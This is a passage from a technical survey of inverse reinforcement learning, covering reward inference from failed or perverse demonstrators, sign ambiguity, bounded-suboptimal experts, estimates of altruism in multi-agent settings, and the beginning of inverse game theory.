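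A factory task with 512 states gave similar results. The successful agent's reward was 0.4 for joining two parts and 0.1 for cleaning part A, while the failing agent's was −2 for joining them and 1 for cleaning part A. In a test with a real telepresence robot, an expert drove the robot politely past a person 47 times. For safety, the 59 failures came from a simulator, where the driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood next to them.

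The failing agent in the factory was good at a different job, and the driver in the simulator was rude on purpose. None of these agents tried to do the task and failed. The experiments show that it helps to know what an agent with another goal does, which is different from learning from honest mistakes.

### A scale from expert to opposite

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Choi and Oh objected that a failed attempt may contain desirable behaviour. They wanted demonstrations of what not to do, and gave every demonstrator a proficiency between −1 and +1, where +1 is an expert and −1 is someone who optimises the expert's reward function with its sign reversed.

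Their method estimates rewards with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a smooth function to scattered points by assuming that similar situations have similar values. For two demonstrators with proficiencies l₁ and l₂, it multiplies the usual similarity by cos(π/2 × |l₁ − l₂|). Between an expert at proficiency 1 and a demonstrator at −1, this factor is −1, so the demonstrator dislikes what the expert likes. For a demonstrator at 0.5 the factor is about 0.71, and for one at 0 it is zero, so the demonstrator's reward function is unrelated to the expert's. The scale therefore cannot represent a beginner who wants exactly what the expert wants but is bad at getting it.

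Lee and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 32 × 32 grid with a complicated pattern of rewards. With 160 demonstrations, 30% of them negative, the learned policy lost 0.12 in value compared with the best policy. A similar method that used only positive demonstrations lost 0.17 with 320 demonstrations. But with only 10 demonstrations, half of them negative, the loss was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for 10 positive ones. All the negative demonstrations came from an agent that optimised the reversed reward, so the test matched the model's assumption exactly.

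### A missed throw

Suppose Nadia can throw each ball at a bell or a stack of tins at a fair. Aiming at the bell is worth 2 more to her, so at temperature 1 she does it on 88% of her throws. The bell rings on a quarter of the throws aimed at it, and never otherwise. Out of 100 throws, 22 ring the bell and 78 count as failures, but she aimed 66 of those 78 at the bell.

| How the analyst treats the 78 failures | Throws counted for the bell | Throws counted for the tins | Inferred difference (true value 2) |
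|---|---|---|---|
| As ordinary choices, ignoring the label | 88 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Discards them | 22 | 0 | No finite value |
| As choices by someone with the opposite goal | 34 | 66 | −0.7 |

Reversing the failures makes Nadia seem to dislike the bell. Discarding them exaggerates her preference, because she was aiming at the bell on every throw that rang it. The method of Shiarlis and colleagues would at least get the sign of her preference right here, since it has to match the successes, which all went towards the bell.

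Now suppose that Tom hates the noise and aims at the tins on 88% of his throws. Out of 100 throws, 97 don't ring the bell, and he aimed only nine of those 97 at it. Reversing his choices would give the right answer for Nadia. An analyst who sees only whether the bell rang could easily treat both sets of misses as the same, but one who sees where each ball was aimed can tell them apart.

However, even a person's aim can mislead an observer about what that person wants. If Nadia wanted the bell to ring but believed that the tins set it off, she would throw at them as often as Tom does. An observer could not tell her throws from those of someone who wants silence.

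### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the sign

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

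If Nadia throws every ball at the bell, at least three explanations fit:

- She wants the bell to ring and always picks the best action.
- She wants it to stay silent and always picks the worst action.
- She wants nothing at all and throws at bells out of habit.

Any planner p has a perverse counterpart −p that treats every reward function as if its sign were reversed, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If −p is given the reward function −R, the two minus signs cancel and (−p)(−R) = p(R). The third explanation uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. Zero reward is therefore consistent with the observed policy, but so is every other reward function, and behaviour alone can't rule any of them out.

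The softmax rule contains the same ambiguity. A reward difference of 2 at temperature 1 predicts the same choices as a reward difference of −2 at temperature −1. Analysts avoid this by assuming that the temperature is positive, which means assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer.

A robot that has to serve Nadia without such an assumption can't guarantee low regret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem on corrupted rewards, according to which, for any policy the robot follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest possible.

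Watching Nadia in more environments would not help. Observing the same optimal agent in many environments reduces some other ambiguities in IRL, but here the minus signs cancel in every environment. At a stall with three bells, for example, the perverse and ordinary explanations would predict the same throws.

Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, does not exclude the perverse explanation, even though that explanation seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both signs takes only a few more symbols, so the perverse pair is about as simple as the original. The program for the habit explanation is also never much longer than the shortest program for any explanation of the policy. Any program that produces a planner and a reward function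 can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, and a little more code turns that policy into a planner that ignores rewards.

They also argue that a sensible account of a human being would be considerably longer, because it would have to specify which behaviours are biases and how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. This argument is a conjecture and is less convincing than the theorem. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may itself work by planning towards that person's goals, in which case the sensible account would be about as short as any other. Even then, it would be at most a few symbols shorter than the version with both signs reversed. The size of that advantage would depend on the programming language, and further observation would not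 increase it.

### Small assumptions that settle it

People infer each other's goals all the time, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These beliefs cannot be learned from observation. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists several possible assumptions. An analyst could assume a particular model of human error, or that regret is a sign of a mistake, or that what people say about their goals mostly agrees with what they do. Another approach is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions.

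Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate that approach with a poker player who has a very strong hand and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. She may want to win money and judge her chances by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. She calls in both cases, though the two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. Seeing whether she estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour could help an observer tell which she wants, but the observer would still have to interpret the parts of her reasoning correctly.

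A much smaller assumption is often enough to determine the sign of Nadia's reward. If the analyst is sure that Nadia would rather not be hit by a ball, and she steps out of the way of one, then she isn't planning perversely. Her throws at the bell then show that she wants it to ring. The analyst also has to assume that Nadia plans the same way in both cases, since a planner could be sensible about flying balls and perverse about bells.

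In the comments on *Future directions*, a reader doubted that there was any relevant difference between a business that maximises profit and one that "anti-optimises" negative profit. The difference doesn't affect predictions of what the businesses do, but it matters when someone builds a machine to maximise the inferred reward, because a machine built for the second business would try to lose as much money as possible.

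### Whether more agents help

Nadia and Tom each have two possible signs, so their throws allow four combinations. In two of these, Nadia and Tom want opposite things, and either both plan well or both plan perversely. In the other two, they want the same thing, and one of them plans perversely. With ten agents, there would be 1,024 combinations.

If the analyst assumes that everyone's planner has the same sign, only two combinations remain, however many agents there are. The analyst then knows that Nadia and Tom want opposite things, but not which of them wants the bell to ring. All the signs can still flip together, even when the agents affect one another or one wants another to fail. This is because if every player's reward function changes sign and every player picks the worst response instead of the best, they all play as before. But under the shared-sign assumption, one reliable fact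 about one agent fixes the sign for everybody.

Lee and colleagues interpret a proficiency of −1 as skilled pursuit of the opposite goal, but someone who shared the expert's goal and always chose the worst action would behave identically. Either interpretation works for an analyst who wants only the expert's reward function. But anyone who wants to help the demonstrator needs to know whether the demonstrator shares the expert's goal or has the opposite one.

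### Imperfect demonstrators with known limits

Most demonstrators pursue their goals, but imperfectly. If the analyst knows an upper bound on how far an agent falls short of the best possible result, that bound serves as a quantitative normative assumption.

Suppose Nadia still aims at the bell 88% of the time and at the tins otherwise, and that d, the value to her of aiming at the bell minus that of aiming at the tins, is between −1 and 1. If d is positive, she loses d on 12% of her throws. If d is negative, she loses its absolute value on 88% of them. So if we know her average loss is at most 0.1, d must be between −0.11 and 0.83, which means it can't be far below zero. If we know only that her average loss is at most 0.9, we can't rule out any value of d between −1 and 1.

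*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies such limits when one expert is known to be optimal. In its simplest example, the optimal expert takes action A₁ and another expert takes A₂. The optimal expert's choice shows only that A₁ is at least as good as A₂. If the other expert falls short by at most ξ, then A₁ can be better by at most ξ. With rewards between 0 and 1, this lowers the largest possible difference from 1 to ξ.

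The weaker expert adds no information if it acts the same way as the optimal one, or if the limit on its loss, ξ, is as large as the largest possible loss. An action it rarely takes is less informative. If it takes A₂ only one time in ten, its average loss is a tenth of the difference, so the difference could be as large as 10ξ. Estimating the feasible set in such cases can also require many more samples.

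In May 2026, Kim and colleagues dropped the requirement for an optimal expert. Their method of intersecting feasible sets assumes that no demonstrator exceeds its declared limit under any of the reward functions the analyst hopes to recover. If a limit is too small, the intersection can exclude the true reward function.

Two proven guarantees bound how badly the truly best policy can score under a reward function in the intersection. One applies when a weighted average of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to the best behaviour. The error is then at most the distance between the two plus the same weighted average of the declared limits. The other applies even if no demonstrator is close to the best, but it requires that every seriously wrong reward function would put some demonstrator over its limit. This works only if the limits are nearly exact, because a generous limit leaves room for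 wrong reward functions.

Kim and colleagues tested both situations on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one test, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knew them all. In the other, each demonstrator knew one different portal and ignored the rest. The table shows how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward function, averaged over 20 random maps. Zero is ideal.

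| What the demonstrators knew | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Intersecting feasible sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One different portal each | Intersecting feasible sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One different portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second test is more impressive because even the twentieth demonstrator was bad at the task. Maximum entropy IRL made almost no progress because it rewards whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them walked past most of the portals. A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Each of the five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools and wrote dummy calls for the other four. The learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one in 64% of cases with one demonstrator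 and 75% with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

These results depended on the limits and also on how the reward function was chosen from the feasible set. A reward function that assigns the same reward to everything always stays in that set, however many demonstrators there are. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues selected the one that most favoured the demonstrators over a baseline policy that they assumed to be worse. They also suggest using known comparisons, in which one demonstrator does better than another by at least a stated margin.

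The analyst can use a failure label in the same way, as a claim that one attempt did worse than another by the standard being learned. Suppose the analyst knows that by Nadia's standard, her throws are worth at least 0.3 more on average than Tom's. She aims at the bell 76 percentage points more often than he does, so 0.76 × d is at least 0.3, and d is at least 0.39. Together with the limit on Nadia's own shortfall, this puts d between 0.39 and 0.83. The analyst therefore knows that d is positive without having to decide whether Tom was clumsy or wanted silence.

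The limits may be unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results, but acknowledge that a more principled method is still needed. Each limit also has to be applied to its own demonstrator. Suppose two people each have a limit of 0.1, and under some reward function one falls short by 0.2 and the other by nothing. The analyst can reject that reward function if the data identify the demonstrators, but if the data are pooled, the average shortfall is 0.1 and the wrong reward function passes.

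## Helpers, hinderers and antisocial cooks: agents that care about each other's goals

Nadia likes the bell and Tom hates it, but neither throws to please or annoy the other. Many agents do care whether someone else succeeds, such as a parent who clears a path for a toddler or a rival who blocks an opponent's path. Their reward functions include other agents' rewards, so an analyst must also estimate each agent's altruism level, which is the positive or negative weight the agent puts on another's reward. The same action can fit very different levels, since someone who opens a door for a colleague may want to help or may just want fresh air.

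### Inferring a goal about a goal

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models this problem with two agents in a maze that contains a flower and a tree. The Small agent wants to reach one of the two, and about 40% of its actions fail. The Large agent's actions never fail, and it can push Small. Half of the scenarios also have a boulder, which only Large can move. Large may want to reach the flower or the tree itself, or it may want to help or hinder Small.

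Small gets a reward at its goal, in some versions with a smaller reward nearby, and pays 1 for each move and 0.1 for staying put. If Large has a social goal, its reward is

ρ × (Small's expected reward) − (the cost of Large's own action)

where ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. The model contains no list of helpful actions. Pushing Small towards the flower, shifting the boulder and stepping aside all count as help if they raise Small's expected reward.

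Large plans by predicting Small's softmax choices from Small's goal. Small doesn't reason about Large's goals and expects Large to move at random, with lower-penalty actions more likely. The nested reasoning about goals therefore stops after one level.

An observer who knows neither agent's goal has to infer both together. For each goal Large might have, the observer calculates the probability of the observed actions under each goal Small might have, weights each probability by how likely Small is to have that goal, and adds the results.

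For example, Large might push Small one step towards the flower. A helper would do this 88% of the time if Small wanted the flower and 12% of the time if Small wanted the tree. For a hinderer, these probabilities are reversed. If Small's earlier steps make it 90% likely that it wants the flower, the push has a probability of 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.80 for a helper and 0.20 for a hinderer, so it multiplies the odds that Large is a helper by about four. If Small were equally likely to want the flower or the tree, the push would have a probability of 0.5 in both cases and would be no evidence about Large's attitude. An observer who was sure of the wrong goal would mistake a helper for a hinderer.

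Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults 96 clips, made by stopping each of 24 scenarios at four points. After each clip, the participants chose a goal for Large (flower, tree, help or hinder) and rated their confidence. The researchers compared these judgements with the predictions of the model and of an alternative that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and whether Large was getting closer to the flower. They fitted the cue weights directly to the participants' answers.

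| Judgements compared | Correlation with the planning model | Correlation with the cue model |
|---|---|---|
| Large wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Large wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Large is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Large is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All goals, after the whole video | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The cues were enough to identify an agent heading for an object, but not to distinguish helping from hindering. They also transferred badly between scenarios. A cue model trained on the scenarios without boulders had a correlation of only 0.42 with judgements of the scenarios with boulders, and 0.36 the other way round. The comparison was imperfect because Ullman and colleagues also chose the range of ρ and some other settings of the planning model for their good fit.

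People and the planning model disagreed about one scenario. Small was already about to enter the room with the flower when Large pushed Small one step closer and then went to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping. The model didn't, because Small would probably have arrived anyway and a helper could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also noted that people often help with goals they think are very unlikely to succeed, which this reward function gives an agent little reason to do.

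The experiment shows that the model reproduces people's inferences about others, but not that those inferences are right, because the agents were animations whose only goals were those the researchers designed them to suggest.

### What the helper knows

Large always knows what Small wants, but real helpers may not. In *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013) tested whether ten-month-old infants take this into account. The 90 infants watched a lion puppet reach through an opening in a wall and grasp a toy four times. Doors then blocked the openings, and two elephant puppets took turns lifting them. One elephant always gave the lion access to the toy it had grasped before, and the other always gave it access to a different toy. Finally, an experimenter held out both elephants and recorded which one the infant reached for.

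The elephants lifted the doors in the same way for every infant. What differed was the earlier scene:

- The lion chose between a duck and a flower while the elephants watched. Of 30 infants, 24 reached for the elephant that gave access to the chosen toy.
- The lion made the same choice with the elephants offstage. Only 14 of 30 infants reached for that elephant.
- The elephants watched, but there was just one toy, so grasping it showed no preference. Again, 14 of 30 infants reached for the elephant that gave access to it.

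Hamlin and colleagues compared these choices with the predictions of a nested model, in which the observer infers both the lion's preference and what the elephants could have inferred from what they saw. This model predicted that 75% of infants would prefer the first elephant in the first condition and 50% in the others. A simpler model, which assumes that the elephants always know what the observer knows, predicted 75% in the second condition too. If we treat these percentages as exact probabilities, the infants' choices are more than 200 times as likely under the nested model as under the simpler one.

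The groups were small, and the researchers excluded another 37 infants, mostly for fussing. In an earlier experiment, infants preferred a puppet that pushed a climber up a hill to one that pushed it down. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* proposed that simple associations, such as a liking for whichever puppet appeared when the climber bounced, could explain this preference. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. The elephant study is less open to the objection about simple associations, because the two elephants' movements were the same in all three conditions.

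### Meaning to help and actually helping

A child who comes along to help with the shopping may slow it down. An altruism level describes what the child wants, not whether the child helped. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people combine what an agent wants with whether it actually helped. In their animations, a red agent has to reach a star before time runs out, and a blue agent can move boxes into or out of its way.

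Their model infers the weight that blue puts on red's reward, much as Ullman and colleagues did. It then simulates red many times without blue to estimate the probability that the result would have been different. A weighted sum of the inferred weight and this probability predicts how much responsibility people will assign to blue for red's success or failure.

In the first experiment, separate groups of 50 people judged blue's intention, what would have happened without blue, blue's effort, and blue's responsibility. Blue's intention and the difference blue made, combined, had a correlation of 0.93 with the judgements of responsibility. The correlation was 0.90 for intention alone and 0.68 for the difference made alone. People gave blue little credit when red succeeded despite blue's attempt to block it.

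In a further experiment, blue could also care about its reputation. It might put a negative weight on red's reward but a positive weight on red's belief that blue was helpful. In one scene, blue picks up a box as if to clear the way but then leaves it there, so red has to turn back and runs out of time. The combined model again did best, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for difference made and 0.83 for intention. But it was the best model for only 14 of the 50 individuals, so people seem to differ in whether they emphasise difference made or intention.

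Faked help can mislead anyone estimating altruism from behaviour. Until blue abandons the box, it acts as a helper would, so an analyst whose model has no term for reputation would estimate a positive weight for altruism. Longer records of behaviour don't always make people more certain. In a final experiment, participants who had seen blue hinder red twice were more divided about its intentions than those who had seen it do so once, which Wu and colleagues call surprising.

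### A number for kindness or spite

The maze and box studies deal with one agent whose attitude is unknown and another who simply wants to get somewhere. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, let every agent have an attitude to the others. In a group of n agents, agent i's reward is

Rᵢ = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + λᵢ × [the average of rₖ(s, aₖ) over the other n − 1 agents k]

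Here rᵢ is the agent's intrinsic reward, what it wants for its own sake, and λᵢ is its altruism level. At λ = 0 the agent is selfish, at λ = 1 it values the others' average reward as much as its own, and at λ = −1 it gains as much from their losses as from its own rewards. The game is zero-sum if every agent has λ = −1, because the rewards then add up to zero. If every agent has λ = n − 1, they all have the same reward function and cooperate fully.

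The formula depends on three assumptions:

- The agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, as people who are familiar with one another might.
- Each agent has one altruism level, which it applies to everybody it meets.
- An agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and on its own action. Others can affect it only by changing the state, for example by leaving a door open.

### Why one partner isn't enough

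Priya sits next to an office door. Opening it is worth +2 to Leo, who often waits outside with his arms full, and −1 to Sana, who sits in the draught. Getting up is worth −c to Priya, so c is negative if she enjoys it. If the open door is worth v to the person with her, her net motive for opening it is λv − c.

When Leo is there, Priya opens the door 73% of the time, so at temperature 1 her net motive is 1. Many combinations of λ and c would produce that motive. The table shows four of them and what each predicts when Sana is there instead.

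| Priya's altruism level λ | Her cost c | Net motive with Leo | Net motive with Sana | Opens the door with Sana there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| −0.5 | −2 | 1 | 2.5 | 92% |

However long we watched Priya with Leo, we couldn't tell whether she is kind, indifferent, or spiteful but fond of opening doors. We could tell by also watching her with Sana. How much she likes or dislikes opening doors is the same in both cases, so it cancels when one motive is subtracted from the other. λ is therefore the difference between the two motives divided by 3, the difference between the two partners' values.

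The estimate of λ is useful only if the partners want noticeably different things. With a true λ of 1 and a hundred observations of Priya with each partner, the standard error is about 0.13. If Sana valued the open door at +1.9, almost as much as Leo does, the standard error would be about 3, too large for the estimate to be useful.

The analyst also needs to know who was with Priya each time. If λ and c are both 1 and she spends equal time with each partner, she opens the door on 43% of occasions. She would open it equally often if she cared about neither partner and slightly disliked getting up (c = 0.3). Attributing an action here therefore means identifying both who took it and whom it affected.

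### The rank condition

The door example takes it as known what Leo and Sana want. Usually the analyst has to infer that from their behaviour, which in turn depends on how they feel about Priya. Villin and Dimitrakakis worked out when all these unknowns can be separated. They assume that the agents play a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) with a known temperature that is the same for everyone. Agent i's choice probabilities π then satisfy

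T × log πᵢ(a | s) = rᵢ(s, a) + λᵢ × r̄(s) + γ × (expected value of the next state) − (value of s)

where T is the temperature and r̄(s) is the average intrinsic reward that the others expect in state s. Agent i's current action isn't part of r̄(s), because everyone moves at the same time. Its altruism can affect its choices only through the value of the next state.

Even if every λ is known, potential shaping still prevents us from uniquely identifying the intrinsic reward from one group's behaviour. Adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the intrinsic reward, averaged over the possible next states s′, doesn't change the predicted behaviour. But the probabilities of the next states depend on what the partners do, so an addition that has no effect with one set of partners will usually change the predicted behaviour with another.

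To make "usually" precise, let Pₐ be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states when agent i takes action a in the first group, and P′ₐ the same for the second group. A change to agent i's reward goes unnoticed in both groups only if there are adjustments φ and φ′, one for each group, such that for every action a

(I − γPₐ)φ = (I − γP′ₐ)φ′

where I is the identity matrix. Setting φ and φ′ to the same constant always works. The rank condition requires that nothing else does. In matrix form, put I − γPₐ next to I − γP′ₐ and stack the resulting rows for all the actions. If there are |S| states, the stacked matrix has 2|S| columns, and its rank must be 2|S| − 1, the highest possible. If the partners in both groups behave identically, Pₐ and P′ₐ are equal, every φ works with φ′ = φ, and the second group adds nothing.

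Even if this condition holds for an agent whose altruism level is known, the agent's intrinsic reward may still be uncertain by an amount that varies with the state, because the analyst hasn't yet determined what its partners want. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that observing every agent in two groups that meet the condition removes this uncertainty. The altruism levels can then be identified exactly, even if they were unknown at the start, and each intrinsic reward is known up to a constant. This can be done with as few as three groups and only one more agent than the game has players. For a two-player game, three people paired in every possible way are enough.

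Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in an earlier version of the paper with full proofs, show why other parts of the model can't compensate for a wrong altruism level. Suppose the analyst overestimates Priya's λ. The state values can absorb only a constant, but the effect of the error varies from state to state. Changing Priya's own intrinsic reward would need one correction for Leo and a different one for Sana. Shrinking Leo's and Sana's rewards would change the predictions of their own behavior. The argument requires their rewards to vary, because if nothing that happened made any difference to them, Priya's feelings about them would never show in her behavior.

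A game can have more than one QRE for given rewards, as the stag hunt did at low temperature, although Villin and Dimitrakakis state that the QRE is unique. The theorem still holds, because the equation above is true in any QRE, but a method that calculates one equilibrium for each candidate reward function could calculate the wrong one.

### Two ways to estimate altruism

Villin and Dimitrakakis turned the theory into two Bayesian methods. The direct method tries candidate rewards and altruism levels, calculates the QRE for each group, and checks how probable the observed actions are under that QRE. Candidates that explain every group well get a high posterior probability. But testing each candidate requires solving several games, and the method assumes that the agents play a QRE.

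The other method first estimates each group's policies from the recorded actions, without considering rewards. It then gives each candidate a weight of exp(−κ × gap), where the gap measures how far those policies are from good play under the candidate's rewards, and κ sets how quickly the weight falls as the gap grows. Villin and Dimitrakakis tried two gaps. The best-response gap is the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone. The softmax gap compares each agent's policy with the softmax response to what the others are doing, and it is zero in a QRE. The softmax gap takes less computation because it only requires evaluating the estimated policies, not searching for better ones.

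The first experiment used randomly generated three-player games with 512 states. The players came from a pool of four agents, which allowed four different groups, and the agents' altruism levels ranged from −5 to 5. Each method received 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided equally among the four. In the table, random guessing would give an altruism error of 1. The reward errors are on a different scale, but lower is better for both.

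| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group | Reward error, four groups | Reward error, one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step, softmax gap | 0.024 | 0.352 | 0.065 | 0.474 |
| Two-step, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 | 0.338 | 1.003 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.091 | 0.120 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 | – | 1.526 |
| MA-AIRL | – | 3.313 | – | 1.555 |

The last two rows show existing multi-agent methods, which Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted to include altruism levels but not to learn from several groups. With the softmax gap, splitting the same amount of data among four groups reduced the altruism error by a factor of about 15. The two-step method took 384 seconds on average, compared with 6,200 for the direct method.

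The direct method did surprisingly well with one group, even though in theory one group is not enough. The data came from agents that played a QRE, as the method assumes, and the method's prior can favour some rewards over others that fit the data equally well. The method was less reliable in four-player games, where it performed worse as the number of trajectories grew.

The prior matters for the two-step method too. In the 2025 version, Villin and Dimitrakakis report that both methods estimated rewards no better than guessing when the prior on rewards was nearly uniform. Estimates were also poor when the agents behaved almost at random or almost perfectly. The theorem guarantees an answer with unlimited data, but at these sample sizes the answer still depends on reasonable assumptions about which rewards are likely.

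### Antisocial cooks

The second experiment used a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*, in which players fetch tomatoes, cook soup and deliver it. Of the three chefs, one valued deliveries, one valued cooking, and one valued both. Two of them worked each shift, and they could pass each other ingredients or block access to the pot. All three were selfish or slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0.

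After learning from 1,000 trajectories, each method produced an artificial partner for one chef, replacing the other. The partner's reward was the estimated intrinsic reward of the chef it replaced, plus the estimated intrinsic reward of the remaining chef multiplied by a chosen altruism level. Villin and Dimitrakakis varied this level from −8 to 8 and compared each partner with an ideal one that knew the true rewards. In the table, "chef's outcome" is the error in how well the remaining chef did, averaged over these levels.

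| Method | Altruism error | Reward error | Error in chef's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step, softmax gap, three pairs of chefs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Two-step, softmax gap, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the observed behaviour | – | – | 0.548 |

The method that had observed all three pairs produced partners close to the ideal at every altruism level, including very high ones, although it had never observed an altruistic chef. When Villin and Dimitrakakis raised the MAMQL partner's altruism level, the remaining chef did no better and sometimes did worse, which is a more worrying failure. A higher level makes the partner work harder toward the goal it has inferred for the chef. If that inference is wrong, the extra effort is wasted or gets in the chef's way.

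The two-step method also did poorly with one pair of chefs, so this isn't mainly a weakness of MAMQL, and most of the improvement came from seeing the chefs with different partners. Engineers should therefore be cautious about building a helpful machine from records of a single pair, even if the machine imitates that pair well.

### When the assumptions fail

The chefs and players in these experiments were all simulated to follow the altruism formula. Real people might not follow it, which could change the estimates. For example, if Priya wrongly believed that Sana wants the door open as much as Leo does, she would open it for Sana 73% of the time out of kindness, and the analyst would conclude that her altruism level is zero. The analyst would make this mistake because the formula assumes that Priya knows what Sana wants. The infants in the elephant study seemed to avoid this kind of mistake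 by considering what a helper could know.

Priya might also like Leo and dislike Sana, with an altruism level of 1 towards him and −1 towards her. If getting up costs her 1, her net motive is 1 with Leo and 0 with Sana. An analyst who assumes she has the same level towards everyone would estimate λ = 1/3 and c = −1/3, and conclude that she is mildly kind to everyone and somewhat enjoys opening doors. Watching her with more partners could show that a single level doesn't fit. The analyst could estimate separate levels for Leo and Sana by watching her at a second door. Two doors and two partners give four motives, which are enough to estimate two altruism levels and two costs, unless the ratio of the first door's value to the second's is the same for Leo and Sana.

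Differences in temperature cause another error. If Priya chooses twice as precisely as her partners but the analyst assumes that everyone is equally precise, her partners' rewards will look half their true size relative to hers. She will therefore seem to care about her partners twice as much as she does.

Some relationships can't be represented by a fixed weight. In *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs*, Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021) point out that a single positive or negative weight can represent only helping and hindering. They note that the economist David Levine's model of altruism and spite is mathematically equivalent to the simplest version of this idea. They define competition, coercion and exchange differently, because the right response then depends on what the other agent intends. In an exchange, each agent helps a little on condition that the other does too.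 If Priya opens the door for Leo only because he brings her coffee, a model with a fixed weight λ will represent the trade as kindness.

The size of the environment is a practical limit. The kitchen has only 3,420 states, and Villin and Dimitrakakis chose the largest layout that fitted in their graphics card's memory. Their methods also require knowing how the environment responds to each action, which researchers who film animals in an arena usually don't know.

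### Rewards that fit but may not be unique

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, designed a method for such recordings. It doesn't need a simulator, further trials or knowledge of how the environment works, and it can handle continuous movement. Zhang and colleagues cite Freihaut and Ramponi's result that behaviour in a game doesn't determine a unique set of rewards, and they look only for rewards compatible with the behaviour, without claiming that these are the true ones.

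The method models each agent's reward as a weighted sum of features of the state it arrives in. For each action, it learns the expected discounted total of each feature from then on, averaged over what the other agents tend to do. Multiplying these totals by the agent's weights and adding the results gives the value of the action. The method adjusts its estimates until the observed actions score higher than randomly drawn alternatives and the totals are consistent from one step to the next.

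Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated games whose true rewards they knew. With continuous movement, the correlation between true and inferred rewards was 0.83 in a cooperative game where two agents had to cover two landmarks. In another game, one agent tried to reach a landmark while an adversary tried to keep it away. The correlation was 0.72 for the first agent but only 0.34 for the adversary.

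They then applied the method to five pairs of mice that had to go to the same zone to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse had become the leader and the other the follower. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mostly on their own location, while the followers' depended more on being near their partner. At a short distance, the difference between leaders and followers was statistically significant (P = 0.026).

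This is modest evidence, since it comes from only five pairs, and its meaning is uncertain. A follower might enjoy company, want the leader to get its reward, or care only about its own reward and stay close because the leader knows where to go. Zhang and colleagues let the rewards depend on each mouse's position and the distance between the mice but included no separate term for what the partner gains, so all three motives could appear as a liking for closeness. Pairing a follower with a leader that tends to choose the wrong zone would help to distinguish these motives, since a mouse that followed only to get its own reward should learn to stop following.

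## Opponents in zero-sum games: when one player's reward is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game such as a penalty shoot-out, whatever one side gains the other loses. Both players therefore have a level of −1 in the altruism formula, whereas it is hard to tell whether a mouse that follows its partner cares what the partner gets. An analyst who knows that a game is zero-sum has only one reward function to find, and can use both players' behaviour as evidence about it.

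Inverse game theory infers players' payoffs, the rewards for each combination of actions, from how they play. It looks for payoffs that would make the observed play an equilibrium, whereas ordinary game theory starts from the payoffs and works out how people will play. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, suggest that it could help audit pricing algorithms by inferring their goals from how they respond to competitors.

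### An unknown payoff in a penalty shoot-out

Suppose Lena takes penalties against Marco in training. She shoots left or right, and he has to dive before he can see where the ball is going. Left and right are from Lena's point of view. The table shows Lena's payoffs, and Marco's are the same numbers with the sign reversed. The analyst knows three of Lena's payoffs and wants to find the fourth, x.

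| | Marco dives left | Marco dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Lena shoots left | 0 | x |
| Lena shoots right | 2 | 0 |

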